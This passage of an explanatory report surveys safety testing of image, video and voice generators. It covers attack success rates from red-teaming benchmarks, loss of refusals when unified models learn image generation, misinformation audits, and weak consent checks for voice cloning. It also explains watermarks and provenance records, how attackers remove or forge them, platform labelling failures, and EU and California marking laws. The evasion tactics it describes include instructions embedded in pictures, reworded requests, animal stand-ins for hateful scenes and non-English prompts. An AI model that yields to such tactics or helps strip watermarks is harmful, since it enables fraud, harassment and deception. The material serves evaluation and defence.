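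Open-weight models often did better on the complicated tasks. OmniGen2's rate was 55.8% for text to image, 26.1% for composition and 17.4% for a series of edits. Stronger safeguards probably don't explain this, because none of the open-weight models showed any sign of a working filter. Lee and colleagues suspect that these models often misunderstand complicated instructions and produce something arbitrary, which is usually harmless.

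The open-weight model Show-o had a 0% attack success rate when its instructions appeared inside a picture, and the judges rated every output harmless. It may have failed to read or follow the instructions. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either a good safeguard or a weak model, and a weak model's successor could become more dangerous just by getting better at the task.

### How much of the gap comes from the test?

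UniSAFE's image and text tasks have different targets. The text requests cover malware, scams and exposed personal data, which have no image category of their own, while copyrighted characters and celebrity endorsements appear only in the image requests. If the image targets were easier to get past a company's rules, GPT-5 would score worse on images even if its safeguards were equally good for images and text.

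Gemini's scores also come from two different models, because Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text. The difference between the scores is useful for comparing Google's products, but it can't show that a single model has weaker safeguards for images than for text.

The AI judges' scores may also make the gap look larger than it is. The next table shows average risk scores for the sample that people also rated. The Qwen row again combines two models, one for images and one for text.

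| System | AI judges, images | AI judges, text | People, images | People, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.65 | 1.56 |
| Qwen | 1.97 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

People and AI judges scored images similarly, but people rated the text as riskier than the AI judges did. By people's ratings, the gap between images and text nearly closes for Gemini, disappears for Qwen, and shrinks but remains clear for GPT-5. The correlation of 0.96 shows only that the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so the AI judges could still be consistently too lenient about text.

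A second test avoids the problem of using different models by comparing text and image output from the same model. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, sent 2,939 harmful requests to a range of models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which generates both text and images. Gemini gave unsafe output for about 1% of text-generation requests and 45 to 50% of image-editing requests.

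That is a large gap within one model, but the requests differed. For some tasks, Peng and colleagues reused published collections of harmful prompts, which companies may have trained their models to refuse. They created most of the editing requests themselves because no suitable collection existed. Using older, published text requests could make the text safeguards look better than they are.

A fairer test would ask one model for the same prohibited content in both media, such as a fake bank letter as text and as an image. This wouldn't work for every kind of harm, since a written description of a nude isn't equivalent to a fake nude photograph of a classmate. Without such a test, the evidence supports a real gap for GPT-5 and probably for Gemini's image editing, but it doesn't give a precise size for either gap.

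### Can learning to draw weaken text safeguards?

Peng and colleagues also found that unified models can lose safeguards that their underlying language models had. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 98.1% of 630 harmful text requests. Of three unified models built from it, Show-o2 responded safely to 89.4%, Tar-7B to 66.0% and Bagel to 51.4%.

The researchers looked for the cause in the first token of each answer. The probability that this token was one that typically begins a refusal was about 94% for Qwen, but fell to 17% for Tar-7B and almost zero for Bagel. An answer that begins by agreeing is more likely to continue with the harmful material.

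Training a model on almost any new task can erode its earlier safety training, so the problem may not be specific to image generation. Show-o2's safety declined less, which suggests that developers can limit the damage. But the result shows that good text safeguards don't automatically carry over when a developer adds image generation. None of the open-weight unified models refused any text-to-image requests, partly because their image-generating component cannot respond in text.

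### Why are outside figures so much higher than OpenAI's?

UniSAFE's image rates for GPT-5 are at least 16 times the 1.64% that OpenAI reported for unsafe pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0. The difference in models doesn't explain the gap, because outside researchers also found very high rates for GPT Image 2, the developer version of the model behind Images 2.0.

*AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on hateful scenes in which cartoon animals stand in for people. Propagandists have long used this technique; the Nazis, for example, drew Jewish people as rats. The researchers took 35 scenes from the message board 4chan and 30 pictures from Wikimedia Commons, then asked the models to recreate them with cats, pigs and other characters. At least two people labelled each result.

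*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 669 requests for pictures that could help someone do harm even if nothing in them looks offensive. The requested pictures included fabricated records, imitation app screens and diagrams of dangerous procedures. Three AI judges scored each generated picture from 1 to 5 for how fully it achieved the harmful purpose.

| Test of the same image model | What the testers asked for | Requests that produced a harmful picture |
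|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (September 2026) | Pictures that break OpenAI's rules | 1.64% |
| Chu and colleagues (November 2026) | Hateful scenes with animals, from text | 66.6% |
| Chu and colleagues (November 2026) | The same theme, by editing a picture | 68.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues (October 2026) | Fake records and screens, harmful diagrams | About 90% |

The last figure combines two results. GPT Image 2 refused 5.4% of the requests, and about 95% of the pictures it made scored above 4.

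The choice of requests matters most. OpenAI tried to trigger many kinds of rule-breaking and reported a failure rate of 0.36% for hate. Chu and colleagues concentrated on one way of expressing hate that filters often miss, so both figures can be right. The language of the requests also made a difference. GPT Image 2 made pictures for 55.8% of the English text-to-image requests and 77.3% of the Chinese ones, and every picture was hateful.

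The testers also define harm differently. UniSAFE counts copyrighted characters and some horror images as failures, while OpenAI judges its models by its own policies. Zhu and colleagues' test counts a fake record as a failure because it could support a lie, although a filter for nudity or gore is not designed to catch it. Their test is therefore more relevant to fraud than OpenAI's overall rate, and its results are consistent with The Atlantic's success in making fraudulent documents with the same model.

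The choice of judge can change the result even when the pictures stay the same. In UniSAFE, GPT-5 nano flagged 42.6% of GPT-5's composition results, while a Qwen model flagged 27.2%. An automated judge can also miss some of the same harmful pictures that a filter misses, which leaves them out of the count.

Chu and colleagues' annotators saw the original scenes, which showed people, before they labelled the animal versions. That probably helped them recognise stereotypes that an ordinary viewer might miss, so the study's rates may be too high for pictures seen without context. The study also used the companies' developer interfaces, whose filters may differ from those in ChatGPT or the Gemini app.

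Safeguards still appear weak in newer image models. The 11 generators in *FVH-Bench* refused an average of 2.45% of requests, and GPT Image 2 refused more than any other. In *AnimalFarm*, Gemini 3.1 Flash produced hateful pictures for 97.2% of text-to-image requests and 84.0% of editing requests. Neither study tested Gemini Omni or ChatGPT Images 2.5, so neither provides an independent check of the small improvement OpenAI reported for Images 2.5.

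Better filters seem possible. In Zhu and colleagues' test, five dedicated safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% when given a general safety policy and 90.8% when told to consider each harmful purpose separately, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures, though its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

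A harmful picture may also be more useful for causing harm than equivalent text. People in Zhu and colleagues' study judged that the pictures supported the harmful purpose more than text versions did. The study measured opinion, not actual damage, but it suggests that equal failure rates for text and image safeguards wouldn't necessarily mean equal risk.

### Are better image models more dangerous?

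Lee and colleagues argue that more capable models are less safe, partly because they found a correlation of 0.53 between image quality and harmful images. They measured quality with GenEval, a test of how accurately a model draws what the user describes. Their published table has four models, and its image averages give a negative correlation:

| Model | GenEval score | Attack success rate, all image tasks | Text to image only |
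|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.68 | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Janus-Pro | 0.80 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| BAGEL | 0.88 | 60.7% | 66.8% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 0.84 | 42.4% | 59.6% |
| Correlation with GenEval | | −0.28 | 0.53 |

The reported figure fits only the text-to-image results, which are the fairer comparison because Show-o and Janus-Pro can't do the other image tasks. UniWorld-V1 does all four, and its average is lower because it produced fewer harmful images in the complicated tasks.

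Four models are too few to support a general conclusion, however. If quality and harm were unrelated and both normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely with four data points. The chance of getting one at least as strong as 0.53 in either direction would be:

$$1 - 0.53 = 47\%$$

The paper's appendix adds no models to the calculation. The correlation for text is stronger, but it is about 0.90 when calculated from the table's numbers, not the 0.96 that Lee and colleagues report.

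*FVH-Bench* offers better evidence. GPT Image 2 refused the most requests, but the harmful pictures it did make were the most useful, with about 95% scoring above 4. Wan 2.7 Image refused the fewest, at 0.45%, but only 17% of its pictures scored that high. The score partly depends on a model's ability, since a clear forged document serves its purpose better than a garbled one. But greater ability would help a forger in the same way, so refusal rates alone are a poor measure of the danger.

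### False news in pictures, video and speech

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, has run similar audits of text, speech, images and video. They provide a rough comparison by one tester:

| System and date | Output | Prompts that produced the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 11 chatbots (January 2026) | Text | More than 28% |
| ChatGPT Voice (February 2026) | Speech | 22% |
| Gemini Live (February 2026) | Speech | 23% |
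| Alexa+ (February 2026) | Speech | 0% |
| Sora 2 (October 2025) | Video | 80% |
| Nano Banana Pro (December 2025) | Images | 100% |

The text figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested the voice assistants. For each of 20 false claims, they asked whether it was true, asked a leading question that assumed it was, and then requested a script presenting it as fact. ChatGPT and Gemini complied with about half of the script requests. (The article gives their rates as 45% and 50% but contradicts itself on which had which.)

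The image and video audits used only requests to create false material, so those script requests are the fairest comparison. On that basis, the figures are about half for speech and 80 to 100% for video and images, a gap that is still substantial but much smaller than in the table. The audits also tested different claims, and a spoken answer can repeat a false claim and then correct it, which is harder to do in a picture.

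In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) got Sora to produce videos for 16 of 20 false claims, including one of election fraud in Moldova. Sora produced only 11 of these on the first attempt, and for the others they reworded the request up to twice, as a determined user would. They left out claims about named public officials because Sora's rules already covered them, so the result doesn't measure how well OpenAI protected politicians.

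Google's image model had no such limit on public figures. In Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Nano Banana Pro made a picture for all 30 false claims on the first attempt. In three cases it added convincing details that nobody had requested, such as a real news presenter in a fake broadcast, so a user can get a more convincing forgery without knowing which details to ask for.

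Alexa+ shows that a voice assistant doesn't have to repeat falsehoods. Amazon attributes this to its safeguards and its partnerships with news organisations. But Blachez and colleagues tested only false claims, so their audit can't show whether Alexa+ also turns down reasonable requests.

Text chatbots may have improved since January. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that they did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. But answering questions about propaganda is a different task from producing it, so this result doesn't show that text safeguards would stop someone who asked for a fake news script.

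All these audits test safeguards at one point in time. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, partly because companies keep changing their safeguards. On 10 October 2025, an indirect description got Sora to make a video resembling Ukraine's president, but the same approach failed on 15 and 16 October.

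### Refusing a video and failing to make one

One test found large differences in how often video generators refused requests for hateful video. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tried 50 prompts between August and October 2025 for its report *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. Sora 2 refused 30 of them, Google's Veo 3 refused ten, Hedra's Character-3 refused two, and the older Sora 1 refused none.

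ADL had shared several prompts with OpenAI after an earlier test, and Sora 2 refused those. Part of its lead may therefore come from fixes for requests OpenAI already knew about. Such fixes still help users, but they make the score less useful for predicting how Sora 2 would handle new requests.

A model that accepts a hateful request may still produce a harmless or unrecognisable video. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for video models, therefore separately measures how often a model fails to refuse and how often its output is harmful. It found closed models generally safer than open ones, though all needed significant improvement. A low harm rate can reflect poor ability rather than good safeguards, as with UniSAFE's weaker image models.

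Most earlier video tests used only written prompts, but newer products also accept photographs. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests videos made from both an image and text, along with filters for each. Combining the two inputs is closer to how someone might animate a photograph of a real person, and it raises the same problem as image composition.

### Consent checks for cloned voices

Voice cloning safeguards have to check that the user has permission to use the voice, which few text requests require. In March 2025, Consumer Reports found in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

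Consumer Reports investigators tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the right to use it. Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better checks. Descript made users read and record a consent statement, but the investigators found this easy to get around. The companies may have strengthened their checks since the review.

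## Do watermarks and provenance records make up for what filters miss?

If filters fail to stop a harmful picture or clip, a mark on the file may still help people recognise it as synthetic. Developers use provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to a file, and watermarks, which are signals hidden in the pixels or sound. OpenAI adds both to images from ChatGPT Images 2.0, and Google DeepMind says that Omni videos made in the Gemini app, YouTube or Flow, its film-making tool, carry both. These marks work well on untouched files from large companies, but they are less reliable once people have edited or reposted the files, and they can't help with fakes from tools that add no mark.

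### How a signed record works

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Apps show this metadata to users as Content Credentials.

When an image generator finishes a picture, the company's software writes a record called a manifest. It names the tool and gives a standard code for the type of source, such as a camera or an AI model. The software also adds a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the image data, which would be different if a single pixel changed. It then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the company holds, and attaches a certificate from a trusted organisation confirming whose key it is.

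To check the file, an app recalculates the picture's hash, which won't match the one in the manifest if somebody has altered the picture. The app then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature, a check that fails if anybody has rewritten the manifest. Finally, it checks that the certificate's issuer is on its list of trusted issuers. If a user edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record and keeps the old one as history.

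Ordinary metadata, like the phone model that helped expose the fake testimony in the Mendones case, has no such signature, so anyone can rewrite it. But even a valid signature shows only who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, so a genuine photograph of a staged car accident could have a valid record.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file without the manifest. Social networks often convert uploads into smaller files and discard the metadata. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, note that people often remove metadata by accident and can easily do it on purpose. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

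### How a detector finds a watermark

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. The following scheme is much simpler than any real product, but it shows how detection works. A generator makes tiny changes to the pixels that encode a secret sequence of 400 bits (zeros and ones). The detector reads 400 bits from any image and counts how many match the sequence. In an unmarked image, each bit matches half the time by chance, so about 200 should match, with a standard deviation of:

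$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 10$$

If 240 bits match, the result is four standard deviations above what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{240 - 200}{10} = 4$$

Only about one unmarked image in 30,000 would match that well, so this is strong evidence of a watermark. Now suppose someone crops and compresses the image until only 212 bits match:

$$z = \frac{212 - 200}{10} = 1.2$$

About one unmarked image in eight would do at least as well, so the detector can no longer tell the watermark from chance.

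In this scheme, a threshold of 231 matches would wrongly flag about one unmarked image in 1,000. A platform that checked ten million unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. Raising the threshold to 240 would cut that to a few hundred, but the platform would miss more weakened watermarks.

The amount of material matters too. If 60% of the bits match, the score for $n$ bits is:

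$$z = \frac{0.6n - 0.5n}{0.5\sqrt{n}} = 0.2\sqrt{n}$$

This gives 4 for 400 bits, 2 for 100 and about 1.3 for 40, so a small crop or a few seconds of sound provides weaker evidence than the whole file. Images have an advantage over text because a picture has millions of pixel values in which to hide a signal, while a scam message may have only a few dozen words. Rewording the message can also remove the signal.

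### What Google has published about SynthID

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, and by October 2025 the company had used the image version on more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues describe two neural networks that Google trains together. An encoder adds the watermark to a finished picture, so it can work with any image generator, and a decoder looks for it. The training goal is roughly:

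$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))), +1) + \ell(g(\tau(x)), -1)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $f$ is the encoder, $g$ is the decoder and $\tau$ is a random edit, such as cropping or compression. The penalty $\ell$ is high when the decoder is wrong, so the first term discourages missed watermarks and the second discourages false ones. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference $d$ between the original and marked pictures below a limit $\epsilon$. A higher limit would allow a stronger watermark, but people might notice it. The watermark can also carry a message, such as the name of the model that made the picture.

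Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, a version of SynthID, with other published methods, setting each to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. On average, SynthID-O missed the fewest watermarks after common edits, and human raters noticed the least damage to picture quality. This is good evidence that a watermark can survive such edits. But SynthID-O is the version Google offers to partner companies, and the researchers give no equivalent results for the version in Google's own products, so readers can't tell how often the checker in the Gemini app makes mistakes. Google also keeps the trained networks private, which makes the watermark harder to attack but harder for outsiders to test.

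OpenAI discloses less. Its card for Images 2.0 describes the watermark as "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific" but gives no error rates.

Invisible watermarks are hard to add to black-and-white images, logos and anything with large areas of uniform colour. A fake letter or receipt is often mostly black text on white, so watermarks may be weaker on some of the images most useful for fraud.

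### Deliberate removal and false marks

Random edits are a poor test of a watermark, because an attacker will look for the edit that damages it most. Gowal and colleagues write that training a watermark to withstand the worst case "remains largely unsolved" and that perfect security is impossible. Google instead aims to make attacks difficult and expensive. That may be enough to stop a person who wants to pass off one fake receipt, but it is less likely to stop a gang that can sell the same removal method to many customers.

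Attackers may also try to put a false watermark on genuine media. Someone caught on video could then point to the mark as proof that AI made the recording. This would increase the liar's dividend, because the liar would have apparent technical evidence instead of a bare denial.

A genuine recording can also gain a real watermark without any attack. Google adds its SynthID watermark to videos edited with Omni as well as those Omni generates, so a real clip carries the watermark if someone uses Omni to change its background. A checker should therefore report that a tool made or altered the file, without calling it fake.

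Journalists and insurers need public watermark checkers, but an attacker can use the same checkers to see whether they have managed to remove a watermark. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many files a person can check, which slows repeated attempts but could also hamper a newsroom with thousands of images to verify.

### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

Indicator, which covers digital deception, published the newest audit of platform labels, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In March 2026, one of its journalists made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content.

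*AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the news industry standards body IPTC, explains many of the failures. Google and OpenAI put their disclosure in a C2PA manifest but use different versions of the standard. Meta's generator used an older metadata field that IPTC maintains. The platforms didn't all read the same formats.

| Platform | Posts labelled | What the platform read |
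|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's records, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's records, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's records, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's records |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's records, apparently no C2PA records |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each read the records of two companies out of three, which would explain why both labelled about two thirds of the posts. IPTC recommends that every generator write both formats. That would be a fairly easy improvement, since it doesn't require a better detector. The device used to upload a file also affected the result, so matching the formats wouldn't fix everything.

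Indicator had run a larger audit, of 516 posts, in October 2025, and every platform except Instagram had improved since then. The results are still poor, even though the test files came from three large companies known to the platforms, which should be the easiest case. A large number of labels doesn't show that a system works. TikTok has labelled more than three billion items, according to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a marketing company's blog post, but it missed about two thirds of the test posts.

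Someone who finds an unlabelled picture can try the generator's own checking tool, if there is one. The publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 large providers in August 2026 and ran 243 tests for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven providers had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from its own company's generator. EBU Spotlight (2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and others introduced detectors over the summer, so the number of detectors may have grown since. A person who doesn't know where a picture came from still has to try several companies' tools.

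### How much does a missing mark prove?

Suppose 20 of 100 images are synthetic, 12 of those carry a readable mark, and no genuine image does. All 12 marked images are synthetic. Among the 88 unmarked images, the synthetic share is:

$$\frac{20 - 12}{100 - 12} = \frac{8}{88} \approx 9\%$$

Finding no mark usefully lowers the chance that a picture is synthetic, from 20% to 9%. But if a platform labelled only 14% of its synthetic images, as Instagram did, an unlabelled image would still have a nearly 18% chance of being synthetic, hardly lower than without checking.

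The result also gets worse when most fakes come from open-weight models that add no mark. Suppose 15 of the 20 synthetic images come from such models, and the other five keep a readable mark at the same 60% rate as before. Only three images then have a mark:

$$\frac{20 - 3}{100 - 3} = \frac{17}{97} \approx 18\%$$

A better watermark for ChatGPT or Gemini would barely change this. Even if all five of those images kept their marks, 15 of the 95 unmarked images (about 16%) would be synthetic. People who want to deceive can also choose a tool that adds no mark, so marks are probably rarer on deceptive fakes than on synthetic images in general.

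Users can remove a separate watermarking program from an open-weight model as easily as they can remove a filter. Some methods build the watermark into the generation process, which makes it harder to switch off, though further training may still remove it. Gowal and colleagues chose a separate encoder for SynthID because Google needed one watermark for many models. Google also controls the servers where those models run.

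How much watermarks and provenance records help depends on the type of abuse. An insurer can ask a claimant for the original file and check it for a watermark. Fideuram's chairman received a fraudulent phone call and had no file to inspect and no time to run a detector during it. A label does little for a woman whose picture Grok has edited, though a mark recording which system made the picture would show her which company to complain to. For phone fraud and sexual harassment, marks can't replace a filter that prevents the fake from being made.

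### Signing genuine photographs at the camera

Another approach is to mark genuine recordings instead of synthetic ones. A camera or phone can hold a private key in a protected chip and sign each picture at capture. An insurer could then accept signed photographs quickly and examine unsigned ones more closely, and courts could use the signature as part of a file's history. This works even against open-weight models, since a forger who can generate a convincing picture still lacks the camera's key.

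A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake, so the signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. Depth sensors could make this harder. Most existing photographs are unsigned, and many cameras still in use can't sign new ones, so for years an unsigned photograph is likely to be ordinary rather than suspicious. Refusing unsigned pictures would exclude people with older phones.

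The details that make a provenance record useful can also compromise privacy. An insurer wants to know when and where someone photographed a damaged car. The same details could identify a protester who filmed the police, or show a violent former partner where someone now lives. Even without a name or location, a permanent device number could link an anonymous photograph to others the same person has posted publicly.

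Designers can reduce this risk by leaving out the location and by using keys that many devices share or that change often. These measures also make it harder to trace a dishonest user or to cancel the key of one compromised camera. Starting in 2028, California will require new cameras to have signing on by default and to let users choose whether to include the information, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713*. That choice protects only people who know about it, and a witness may not think to change a camera setting before filming an emergency.

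### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels appear to affect how people judge content, but not always as intended. Altay and Gilardi, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), found that an AI label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less willing to share them. The effect held for both true and false headlines, whether a person or an AI had written them, so the label lowered trust without helping people tell true from false.

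Labelling only some items can also make the rest seem more reliable. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, people were more inclined to believe false headlines that had none. AI labels might likewise make an unlabelled fake more convincing than it would be if nothing were labelled, especially on platforms that miss a third or more of synthetic posts.

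Both experiments used headlines, and a realistic video may affect people differently. Billo describes a Copenhagen Business School experiment in which emotional social media posts labelled as AI-generated drew about 46 points less emotional engagement than identical posts labelled as human-made. But engagement doesn't measure belief, since someone can accept that a post is accurate and not care to respond.

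These findings support using a more precise label, such as "edited with AI" with a note of what changed, over a general warning. However, a detailed label is harder to take in while scrolling quickly. It also depends on a complete provenance record, which a file may have lost by the time anyone sees it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union and California both now require providers to mark synthetic media, but some duties for platforms and cameras haven't started.

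| Start date | Where | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | New AI systems must mark their output, and organisations using AI must disclose deepfakes |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Large providers must embed hidden disclosures and offer a checking tool |
| 30 September 2026 | California | The same duties, in amended form, cover smaller providers too |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Systems already on the market before August must mark their output |
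| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms must detect and display provenance data, and model-hosting sites have new duties |
| 1 January 2028 | California | New cameras must embed disclosures by default |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a format that machines can detect. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that amendments gave systems already on sale four extra months to comply. That delay ended on 2 December, the day the ban on nudification tools took effect. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that material that entered circulation before August needs no mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where feasible.

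The EU now requires providers to mark AI output, and the maximum fine for failing to do so is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, a Chinese news site, 2026). The article adds that systems which only assist with editing and don't substantially change the input are exempt. Providers must comply while officials are still writing common technical standards for marking and detection.

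Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes of real people, places or events, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes. The Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so this duty doesn't cover a schoolboy who makes a fake picture of a classmate. It does cover professional fraudsters, but they are unlikely to comply.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice with more detailed measures, published in its final form on 10 June. Regulators will focus on whether early signatories follow the code, according to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026). The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on 18 November, has 266 names, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which releases open-weight image models. xAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs are not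 on it. Companies that haven't signed must still obey Article 50.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It first applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, SB 1000, signed on 30 September, removed that threshold immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). As far as technically feasible, providers must embed a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free tool for checking the disclosure, which can be another company's. Small changes such as cropping and resizing don't count as AI alterations, and the tool generally can't reveal personal information without consent.

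The amendment also dropped a requirement that providers offer users a visible label. The bill's author worried that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). But from January large platforms will have to show users whether a file's provenance data identifies it as AI-generated, so users there could still assume that files not identified this way are authentic.

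The platform rules come from a separate bill, AB 2713. Its text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires platforms to let users inspect provenance data and forbids them from knowingly stripping it, as far as technically feasible. This addresses the failures Indicator's audits found more directly than a duty on generators does. But platforms can ignore data that isn't compatible with widely adopted standards, so they may still not read a company's private watermark. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the new protections as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", which sounds broader than AB 2713's rule for large platforms.

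The California act carries a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Only public authorities can sue, so someone deceived by an unmarked fake can't use the act to claim damages from the company that failed to mark it.

Both laws can apply to open-weight models to some extent. The EU's marking duty has no general exemption for open-source systems. From January, California will ban model-hosting sites from knowingly offering systems that don't meet its disclosure rules. If a California provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified its model so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. A warned licensee has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it.

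These rules could make unmarked models harder for casual users to find. But providers don't have to monitor what licensees do, and the rules don't affect sites outside California's reach or copies already on people's computers.
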